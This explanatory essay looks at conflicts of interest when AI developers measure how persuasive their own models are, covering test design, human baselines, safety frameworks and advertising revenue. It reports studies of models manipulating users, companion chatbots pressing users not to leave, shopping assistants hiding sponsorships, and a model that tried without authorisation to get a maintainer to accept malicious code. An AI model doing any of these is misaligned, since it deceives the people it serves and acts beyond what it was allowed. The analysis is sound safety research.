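# Conflicts of interest when AI developers test how persuasive their own models are

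## How AI persuasion is tested and what counts as a conflict of interest

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can change people's minds in conversation. Researchers have measured this effect on political opinions, charitable donations and choices about money and health. The companies that build the models also run such tests. They decide how to test, which results to publish and what result would delay a release, and they earn money from the model after it is released. Whether this is a problem depends partly on what a persuasion test measures and partly on what counts as a conflict of interest.

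### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. A doctor who explains the evidence on smoking persuades, and so does a salesman who invents a deadline. Manipulation is unfair persuasion, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the words in roughly this way, but *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses "persuasion" only for the fair kind.

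Rational persuasion and manipulation are harder to tell apart in a transcript than in theory, because a speaker can use both. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. Philosophers also disagree about how to define manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts describe it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each description fits some ordinary cases poorly. For example, if manipulation has to be hidden, a guilt trip does not count, since the victim usually notices it.

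Regulators and companies also use the term "harmful manipulation" for large-scale harm that a model causes by influencing people. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" and lists persuasion and deception among the means, as quoted in the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025). Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the Code, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

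### Efficacy and propensity

Tests of AI persuasion can measure efficacy, which is how much a model changes beliefs or behaviour when it tries, and propensity, which is how often it attempts persuasion or uses manipulative tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, measured both. The researchers gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. They also told it to use specific manipulative tactics with some participants and to avoid deception with others. A second language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when Gemini was told to use manipulative tactics, and in 8.8% when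 it was told not to deceive.

On most measures, the researchers detected no difference between the group given the more manipulative version and the other group, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change. A low propensity score is therefore poor evidence of low efficacy, and vice versa. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because a participant whose belief shifted may have responded to a sound argument or to a manipulative one.

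Some tests measure only whether models will try to persuade, not whether they succeed. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI asked models to argue for things like torture and human trafficking, and counted how often they tried. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all such requests, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so less than 10% of the time. A model could score badly on this test without convincing anyone.

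### The standard experiment

Most tests of how well AI persuades people share one design. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), working at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used a typical version in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The institute is a government body that tests advanced AI. The researchers recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then assigned them at random to chat by text with an AI trying to persuade them, a human trying to do the same, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, after which participants rated the statement again.

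The group with the neutral chat is the control. People's answers drift when someone asks them the same thing twice, because they have had second thoughts, or lost interest, or guessed what the researchers hope to see. The control group shows how large the drift is without any persuasion. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a gap between them at the end should come from the conversations. The effect is then a subtraction:

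persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

In practice researchers also adjust for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

An invented example shows how much room this leaves for description. Suppose that all three groups start at an average of 50.

| Group | Before | After | Change | Change over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
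| Control | 50 | 51 | 1 | |
| Human persuader | 50 | 58 | 8 | 7 |
| AI persuader | 50 | 60 | 10 | 9 |

If a company's model moved people 9 points more than a control and humans moved them 7 points more, the company could accurately report the result in several ways. It could say "9 points over control" or "2 points over humans", which sounds like much less. It could also say "29% more persuasive than humans", since 9 is 29% more than 7.

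Whether the company can also say "on par with humans" depends on how many people took part. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, most people land within 20 points of their group's average. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the 2-point gap is about 3.9 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −1.9 to 5.9. That range includes zero, so the researchers would report no statistically significant difference, which a press office might shorten to "on par". With 2,000 people in each group, the margin falls to about 1.2 points and the range becomes 0.8 to 3.2, so the same averages would show that the AI is more persuasive than humans.

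"On par" is the weakest of these claims, because a small enough study will miss almost any difference. Researchers who want to show parity would have to say beforehand how small a gap counts as no difference, and recruit enough people to rule out a bigger one.

In April 2024, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. People read arguments of about 250 words and rated their support for a claim on a 1 to 7 scale before and after. The human-written arguments scored highest, but their lead over those from Claude 3 Opus, then the company's best model, was not statistically significant, and Anthropic described the model as "roughly as persuasive as humans". Axios (2024) dropped "roughly" from its headline, *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans*. This made the model look stronger, though the same wording would understate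 a model that had scored slightly above the humans. Anthropic released the data and acknowledged that its human writers were not experts.

### Choices that move the result

That last admission matters because "humans" can mean very different people. The human baseline is the group whose persuasive success researchers compare with the model's. Hackenburg and colleagues used several, with the same scale and the same ten policy issues throughout:

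| Human baseline | Points over control |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople, recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |

The AI models in the study beat all of these groups. A weaker model that scored 7.5 would look far better than humans if compared with random laypeople, about equal if compared with canvassers, and worse if compared with coached debaters.

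Some researchers don't use human persuaders. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements. Akbulut and colleagues compared theirs with "flip cards", short written arguments that favoured one side. Because the cards are also persuasive, a model has to persuade more people to outperform them than to outperform a neutral chat. In the health part of that study, the cards worked unusually well, and the model, when not instructed to manipulate, strengthened people's existing beliefs less often than the cards did. Readers would misinterpret that result if they took the cards for a neutral control.

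Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, further training or removal of refusals. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models. Telling a model only to be as persuasive as it could produced an average effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 when it was told to pack in facts and evidence. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn, which raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9. A developer that tests only with the plain prompt will report a lower number than a determined user could reach. Anthropic's 2024 score was an average over four prompts, although the one that let the model make up facts was the most persuasive overall.

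The measured effect also depends on when participants give their second rating. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who responded. Both numbers are valid measures of how persuasive the models were. Simon adds that even a 10-point shift is modest, about enough to take someone from mildly disliking beer to feeling lukewarm about it, and that outside a paid study the hard part is getting people's attention. This is a fair caution about what any of these scores predict, but it applies much less to comparisons between models that went through the same test.

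### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers often have financial ties to companies whose products they prescribe or study. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) defines one as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes the passage with Thompson's examples, in which the primary interest is a patient's welfare or the validity of research and the secondary interest is financial gain.

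In *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. A conflict can therefore exist even if it hasn't affected anyone's judgment, and saying that someone has one doesn't accuse them of wrongdoing. The secondary interest is usually legitimate too. A company may properly want revenue, for example, and this becomes a problem only when revenue outweighs the primary interest in decisions that should rest on that interest.

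People who are told they have a conflict of interest often reply that money would never sway them. The committee behind the 2009 definition considered this irrelevant because outsiders cannot reliably judge motives, investigating them would be intrusive, and people can be influenced without noticing. A better reply is that others should judge the results and ignore the finances. The committee answered that most people who depend on a result cannot check it, that experts may be able to check it only after the damage is done, and that many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side.

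Persuasion tests involve many close judgment calls like this. A team might choose laypeople as its human baseline because they cost less to recruit, because earlier studies used them, or because the comparison will look good, and readers of the published result cannot tell which.

For an AI developer, the primary interest is an accurate account of how persuasive a model is, followed by a sound decision about releasing it. The secondary interest is the money the model will earn. The comparison with medicine is imperfect because doctors have professional duties to their patients, whereas a company also answers to its shareholders and is expected to look after its own sales. The definition applies most naturally to the employees who run the tests and approve the release. It applies to the company as a whole to the extent that the company has told the public it will look for dangerous abilities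 and act on what it finds.

The definition is also broad enough to include any firm that tests its own product, though most such testing causes no scandal. How much the conflict matters depends on the size of the secondary interest and how much discretion the tester has.

### The three decisions a developer controls

A developer has discretion over three decisions in persuasion testing: what to measure, what to publish and where to set the threshold. The first includes all the choices described above, such as whether to test efficacy or propensity, which baseline to use and how much elicitation to do. The other two are reflected in the developer's safety framework and system card. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tracks and what it does when they appear. A system card, also called a model card, is published with a model and reports its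 tests and risks.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve developers. All the frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold back a release. Developers write these policies themselves and can revise them, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks.

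The first decision can determine the third. Suppose that a framework requires extra safeguards once a model is "more persuasive than humans". In the invented experiment, the same model could fall on either side of that threshold even though every rating is genuine. It crosses the threshold with 2,000 people in each group, but not with 200 if the company waits for a statistically significant result. If the company had hired debaters who moved people by 11 points, the model would have scored below the human baseline.

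## Three views on who should test for persuasion, and when

People who agree that developers have this much discretion still disagree about whether to reduce it. Some would leave testing to the developers because they know their models best. Others think that testing before release is the wrong way to address persuasion, whoever runs the test, and that monitoring how people use a model after release does more good. Critics of both positions object to any company evaluating a product it sells. Who should check a model and when are separate questions, so a person could want outsiders to do the monitoring after release.

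### Developers testing their own models

The practical case for in-house testing is strong. Some commercial models refuse requests like FAR.AI's for arguments in favour of torture, so an outsider with an ordinary account learns little about how convincing those models could be on such topics. The developer can run a version without the refusals. It also has records of how customers use its models, engineers who know how to get the most out of them, and the chance to test before anyone else has access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues want far more outside evaluation in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), but they accept that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough, depending on how people will use the system.

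OpenAI argues from speed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes automated tests that can "keep up with this faster cadence" of model improvements, alongside slower expert-led reviews. An outside body that had to negotiate access for every update would struggle to match that pace. But speed is less useful in testing persuasion than in testing hacking, where a computer can check whether a model broke into a system. The standard persuasion experiment needs hundreds or thousands of people, and an automated version is quick only because it leaves them out.

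Defenders of in-house testing can also point out that a company whose chatbot talks customers into harming themselves can expect lawsuits and bad press, so it has its own reasons to look for the problem early. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this from interviews with ten people at for-profit and nonprofit developers. One named "the desire to reduce risk surface" as a motive for testing. Others described intensive testing for hate speech and similar content because it damages reputations. Developers also reported more consistently on this subject than on any other.

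Worry about reputation can also keep a company quiet. Another interviewee said of environmental costs that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". The two cases may differ in whether the public would notice the failure even if the company reported nothing. A screenshot of a chatbot using a slur can spread within hours. But a person talked into a bad investment or a new political opinion by a chatbot may never realise that the model had much to do with it, so persuasion is closer to the environmental case.

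*Data-Centric Governance* (2023) accepts that companies should evaluate their own products, but warns that those in a hurry to capture a market will press their evaluation teams "to certify those products prematurely". It proposes independent authorities that would keep the test data secret, because a developer can often score well on a public test by training on the answers. That danger applies to automated persuasion tests, but much less to experiments with people, because a company can't train on answers that participants haven't given yet.

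The main reply to the case for in-house testing is that a developer could share most of its advantages with outside testers by giving them a model without refusals, a sample of usage data and several weeks to work. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that hold this information largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays for it and what the public sees. They also cite reports that developers have restricted evaluators' access and demanded results at very short notice. If outsiders do poor work under such conditions, that is a weak reason to leave testing to the companies that set those conditions.

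Testing for persuasion also requires less help from the developer than testing for most dangerous capabilities. Outside researchers, Hackenburg and colleagues, ran the experiments in which AI out-persuaded canvassers and debaters. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results "definitive" in his newsletter, *Import AI 462* (2026). But outsiders tend to be late. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) notes that studies before June 2026 covered only models from 2024 and 2025. A company that relied on such studies would have released its model long before they appeared. Early access is therefore the hardest advantage for outsiders to replace without the company's cooperation.

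### Watching use instead of testing before release

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, it said it would address the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It added that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and cited as examples its work on technical standards and state laws that help people trace the origin of digital content. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the quoted passage in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

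Supporters of this position argue that the harm depends on much more than the model. A persuasive message that does little in a single chat can do a great deal in a campaign that reaches ten million people. A laboratory test measures the effect on participants who have agreed to listen, but it doesn't show who will use the model, for what purpose or with how large an audience. A test that ends before release also can't show whether the effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues had to wait five to ten months to learn that most of the effect they measured had faded. Investigators who monitor a model in use can find real campaigns and close the accounts behind them.

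One AI safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI partly agreed. He spoke to Fortune anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service. He also said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk of a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

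Persuasive ability can fairly be called "ambivalent". Linch cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. Under a threshold based on efficacy, that result would count as a danger sign.

Mowshowitz agrees that society has to deal with much of the problem, and objects mainly to what OpenAI's position would mean for much stronger models. The company's earlier framework reserved its highest level of persuasive ability for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. He doubts that any society-wide measure could cope with such a model. He also criticizes one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk, that the harm must be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. He argues that harm from persuasion might seem remediable in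 theory, but people whom a model has persuaded may not want to undo it. Nobody has shown that current models are near the framework's highest level, but his argument still supports continued measurement, because without it a developer would have trouble knowing that a model was getting close.

### Laboratory effects and real-world effects

The best evidence for OpenAI's position is that large effects in experiments have not produced visible effects outside them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans spending about 90% of that, and acknowledged that the ads had not worked very well. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but polls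 in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This is weak evidence about conversational AI, because the experiments that caused the alarm measured the effect of dialogue rather than of advertisements made with AI. Polling errors also have many causes, so a one-point effect from AI could easily go unnoticed in a four-point error.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more informative. A few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied at all, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every million voters, that means 17,000 who reply and between 1,700 and 3,400 who stay for an hour. An hour is a strict standard, much longer than a typical laboratory chat, so suppose generously that everyone who replied moved by 10 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the effect found in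 experiments. The average shift across all the voters would be:

10 points × 0.017 = 0.17 points

A model twice as persuasive would raise this to only 0.34 points. A test before release can estimate the 10 in this calculation, but the 0.017 depends on whether people choose to answer.

Simon, who also sees attention as the main obstacle, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching them, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would matter to campaigns, but it is far from the nearly free mass persuasion that some people fear.

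*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) finds that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence operations, but their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models. The report described five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

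Linch weighs the same conflict between experiments and experience, and estimates that current AI is more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional persuader. This estimate is lower than the June 2026 experiments alone would suggest. In one of them, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children, but Linch notes that the donations were fractions of a pound.

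Linch also describes a case in which a developer's test gave a lower figure than a live experiment. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments its models wrote in the style of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their opinions. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of the human writers. Researchers in Zurich later ran the same model on the forum without telling users, and its accounts reached about the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because judging an argument differs from being persuaded by it. The live accounts also lied, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Still, the result fits the idea that persuasion is limited mainly by getting people's attention, because people who post on that forum have already agreed to read the replies.

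The campaigns that Tadepalli and DiResta studied had to win the attention of strangers, but a popular assistant already has the attention of users who come to it for advice, and its developer decides how it behaves. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* notes that conversations with AI can shift people's views even when the system isn't meant to persuade. Tadepalli looked only at politics and social media, so the lack of evidence there doesn't settle what happens in private conversations, which leave little public trace.

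Relying on monitoring also leaves the developer in control of the evidence. Anyone with a research budget can repeat a persuasion experiment on a released model, but outsiders need OpenAI's permission to search its conversation logs, and the company chooses which accounts to investigate and which cases to describe. Reuel and colleagues note that developers rarely report how people use their closed models, which outsiders cannot download and run themselves. Even the evidence that influence operations have failed comes partly from OpenAI, whose investigators can only report the operations they catch, which may be the clumsier ones. Giving outsiders access to logs would be harder than giving them access to models for testing, because sharing logs can expose users' private conversations. Monitoring is also of little use once a developer lets people download a model, because they can then run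 it on their own computers.

AI models can try to persuade individuals outside any political campaign. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident that the institute saw during testing in the summer of 2026. A model that was supposed to be solving a cybersecurity challenge tried, without authorisation, to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. Restrictions on political campaigning would not cover such a case.

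The institute adds that real cases like this do not show how effective AI influence is, which its experiments with more than 80,000 participants were designed to measure. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, gives another reason to keep testing. Linch places today's models within the human range of persuasiveness but thinks it reasonably likely that they will soon exceed the best human persuaders. If so, the small effects seen in 2026 are a poor guide to what the next models will do.

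### Not grading a product you sell

Reaction was mixed when OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Goldman and Kahn report that several experts praised the company for publishing the document at all. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see the update, but he accused OpenAI of quietly reducing its commitments by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular use. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe thought OpenAI might be moving from treating persuasion as a core risk to treating it as a matter for regulation and usage rules.

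Others were harsher. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated media, called the decision a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. "One has to wonder whether OpenAI is simply focused on chasing revenues," he wrote. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, was concerned about "moving the goalposts" and found it troubling that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their models were getting closer to it.

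Two other critics, Gary Marcus and Max Tegmark, accused the companies of racing each other at the expense of safety. Marcus was responding to a clause that is not specific to persuasion. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Only Etzioni linked the persuasion decision to money, and he presented the link as a suspicion. None of the critics Goldman and Kahn quote asked for outsiders to run persuasion tests. Bogen came closest when she said that "voluntary commitments only go so far". Kalkar and colleagues make the general complaint more directly, writing that AI companies "set their own rules and grade their own homework".

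Persuasion may be the worst case for self-grading because the ability is itself worth money. A model that is good at changing minds can sell products, raise funds and keep people talking. Other dangerous abilities are valuable too. OpenAI expects great benefits from AI in science and engineering, including from the biological, chemical and cybersecurity skills that its framework still tracks, so the profit motive alone cannot explain why the company dropped persuasion. But a developer can sell a model that helps biologists and train it to refuse questions about making pathogens without losing many sales. It is much harder to separate the skill used in honest selling from the skill used in dishonest selling, so a developer that limited its model's persuasive power might be limiting something its customers pay for.

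Reuel and colleagues provide some evidence that developers are less forthcoming than outsiders. They scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources, mostly by third parties, that were published after release. The scale ran from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

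The gap is weaker evidence against developers than it appears. The study covered subjects such as bias, privacy and energy use, but not persuasion. It scored how much detail a report gave, not whether the evaluation was sound. The researchers found third-party work by searching for evaluations on each subject, but gave a developer's report 0 for each subject it left out. Some of the difference therefore comes from comparing specialised studies with general product documents, although the developers chose what to leave out of those documents.

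The main reply to the critics is that outside evaluators also have conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, have substantial ties to the industry through wealthy donors, foundations and staff who move between the industry and these organisations. He criticises the forum's independence rules for overlooking recent employment and pending job offers. Evaluators who want access to the next model also have a reason to go easy on the current one, and the rules cannot remove that incentive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they were concerned about trade secrets.

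This shows that an evaluator can be outside a company without being independent of it. That is a poor argument for in-house testing, because the developer's own staff depend on the company for their salaries and future work. The problem is also smaller for persuasion than for capabilities that can be tested only with privileged access. Academics who buy ordinary access to a released model and recruit their own participants don't need the company to invite them back, though they still need funding.

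### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts. The case for in-house testing depends on a developer's commercial interests being compatible with candour about its models, or at least not strongly discouraging it. It is not obvious in advance whether those interests favour overstating or understating a model's persuasiveness. A company may want to impress advertisers with how persuasive its model is while assuring regulators that the model is harmless, and the same experiment can supply a figure for each audience.

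An incentive to overstate or understate a model's persuasiveness matters more if it has already affected decisions. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework fits both the company's explanation and the one Etzioni suspected, so it cannot settle which is right. A pattern of decisions would be better evidence. Honest differences over method would be a less likely explanation if developers kept choosing weak human baselines when they wanted to advertise a model and strong ones when it was near a threshold, or published reassuring results more readily than worrying ones.

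AI companies have been testing persuasion for only a few years, so there has been little time for a pattern to emerge. Drug and tobacco companies have studied their own products for much longer. Their records can show whether commercial interests distort research mostly through fabricated data or through choices about what to compare and publish, which can mislead even when every number is accurate. If those choices are the main problem, checking a developer's arithmetic would miss it.

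Critics of self-grading also need to show that outsiders do better. Developers and outsiders could test the same model against the same baseline, put the same effort into eliciting its abilities, and compare results. If the results matched, the case for moving the tests to outsiders would rest mainly on who chooses the design and who can publish. OpenAI's supporters would still ask whether either score predicts harm. The answer depends on whether the need to get people's attention continues to limit AI persuasion as more people turn to chatbots for advice.

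## How developers profit from persuasive models

Chatbots already have their users' attention, and developers earn money from it by selling subscriptions and advertising, charging other businesses to use their models, and increasingly letting people shop inside a conversation. These sources of income reward different kinds of influence, so the pressure on a company's persuasion tests depends partly on how it makes money.

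### Subscriptions, advertising and companionship

OpenAI's consumer subscriptions cost $8, $20 or $200 a month, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users*. A flat fee gives a company a reason to keep customers coming back, but not to keep them talking for hours, because every reply uses computing power the company must pay for. Advertising gives it a reason to prolong conversations, since longer ones have room for more ads.

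PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that OpenAI put off advertising and work on shopping agents in December 2025 to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. In February 2026, the company began showing ads to American adults on the free and $8 tiers. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past interactions with ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By August, it had launched ads in Britain, Brazil, Japan and several other countries.

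Revenue from ChatGPT ads grew quickly. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at an annual rate of $1 billion, less than 200 days after the ads launched. In early December, the company's chief financial officer gave a rate of $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure scales up a recent period that included Cyber Monday, and the rate before the holidays was $2 billion. A full year at $3 billion would be less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2026.

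OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust above revenue. It also suggested that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions before deciding whether to buy. Such an ad would be a persuasive conversation with someone who is already interested, and keeping it separate from ChatGPT's ordinary answers would not make it less convincing.

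Other companies have built advertising or shopping into their AI products. Google shows ads around its AI-written search summaries and, in some markets, inside them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Meta's assistant has a shopping mode, and Perplexity's users can buy products without leaving the service.

Anthropic has refused to carry ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one that depends on ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. It adds that even clearly separate ads would reward the company for keeping people in the chat, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. The argument is sound, but Anthropic profits from making it, and made it in a Super Bowl ad, as PPC Land reported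 in *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. Even without ads, Anthropic sells subscriptions, which people cancel if they stop coming back, and it wants Claude to handle purchases for users who ask.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have the clearest interest in keeping users, because the conversation is the whole product. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how chatbots on Replika, Character.ai and other apps responded when a user, played by a GPT model, said goodbye. It sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, which included implying that leaving would hurt the companion and pressing the user with questions. Because GPT played the user, this part of the study measured the companions' tendency to use manipulative tactics, not how well those tactics work on people.

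### Chatbots that sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best measurement of what persuasion could be worth to a seller. In the study, 2,012 Americans who read e-books each chose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Software had secretly marked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

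Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score in the table is the share of the books each participant named that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
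| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made little difference until the researchers told the model to persuade. A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first would sell about 268 of those books per 1,000 shoppers, and one that argued for them would sell about 612. A company earning a commission on each sale would therefore make 2.3 times as much from the second chatbot. Even the version that hid its purpose would bring in about 50% more than neutral descriptions. The difference between the labelled and unlabelled versions was not statistically significant.

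The models seem to have persuaded people more by making the unsponsored books less appealing than by praising the sponsored ones. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them without enthusiasm. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the link may not be causal.

The experiment probably overstates how easily a chatbot could steer people who are spending their own money. Nobody paid for a book, and when the researchers offered a dollar instead, only 30% to 39% of each group kept the one they had chosen, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Salvi and colleagues note that people steered by the chatbot kept their books as often as everyone else, which they interpret as real conviction. But since most people in every group took the dollar, they may not have cared much which book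 they got. People who don't care much are easy to steer, so a bigger decision, such as buying a laptop or choosing a mortgage, would be a harder test.

That study measured how well models persuade when ordered to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 23 models favour a sponsor when given a milder instruction and some choice. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a travel company that earned extra commission from certain airlines and wanted the assistant to favour them. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

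In a second test, the user had already chosen a cheaper airline. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time. One kind of commercial pressure may therefore affect a model's answers even when another kind does not.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the work on twelve models, ten of them open models that anyone can download, and confirmed the main findings. When told to promote payday lenders, most of the models also directed a user in financial distress to them. In the flight test, however, users could protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut sponsored recommendations by the open models from 46.9% to 1.0%.

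In their first attempt at the replication, Maier and colleagues measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%, while the original study implied about 65%. Their rate was wrong because they had set too low a limit on the output length of the model that graded the answers. They found the error only because they had a published number to compare with theirs. A developer testing an unreleased model has no such number, and may look less hard for a mistake when the result is reassuring.

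In both flight studies, a travel company, not the model's developer, gave the instruction. Much of the industry works this way, with developers charging other businesses for access to their models. A business that earns more with a persuasive model will use it more and pay its developer more, even if the developer never shows an ad.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) used a simulation without human shoppers to test whether a shopping assistant could steer choices through the questions it asks, for example by asking about battery life when the sponsored phone has the best battery. A mild commercial instruction made no difference. An explicit order to ask slanted questions steered the choice, even though the part of the system that made the recommendation had no information about sponsors.

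### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

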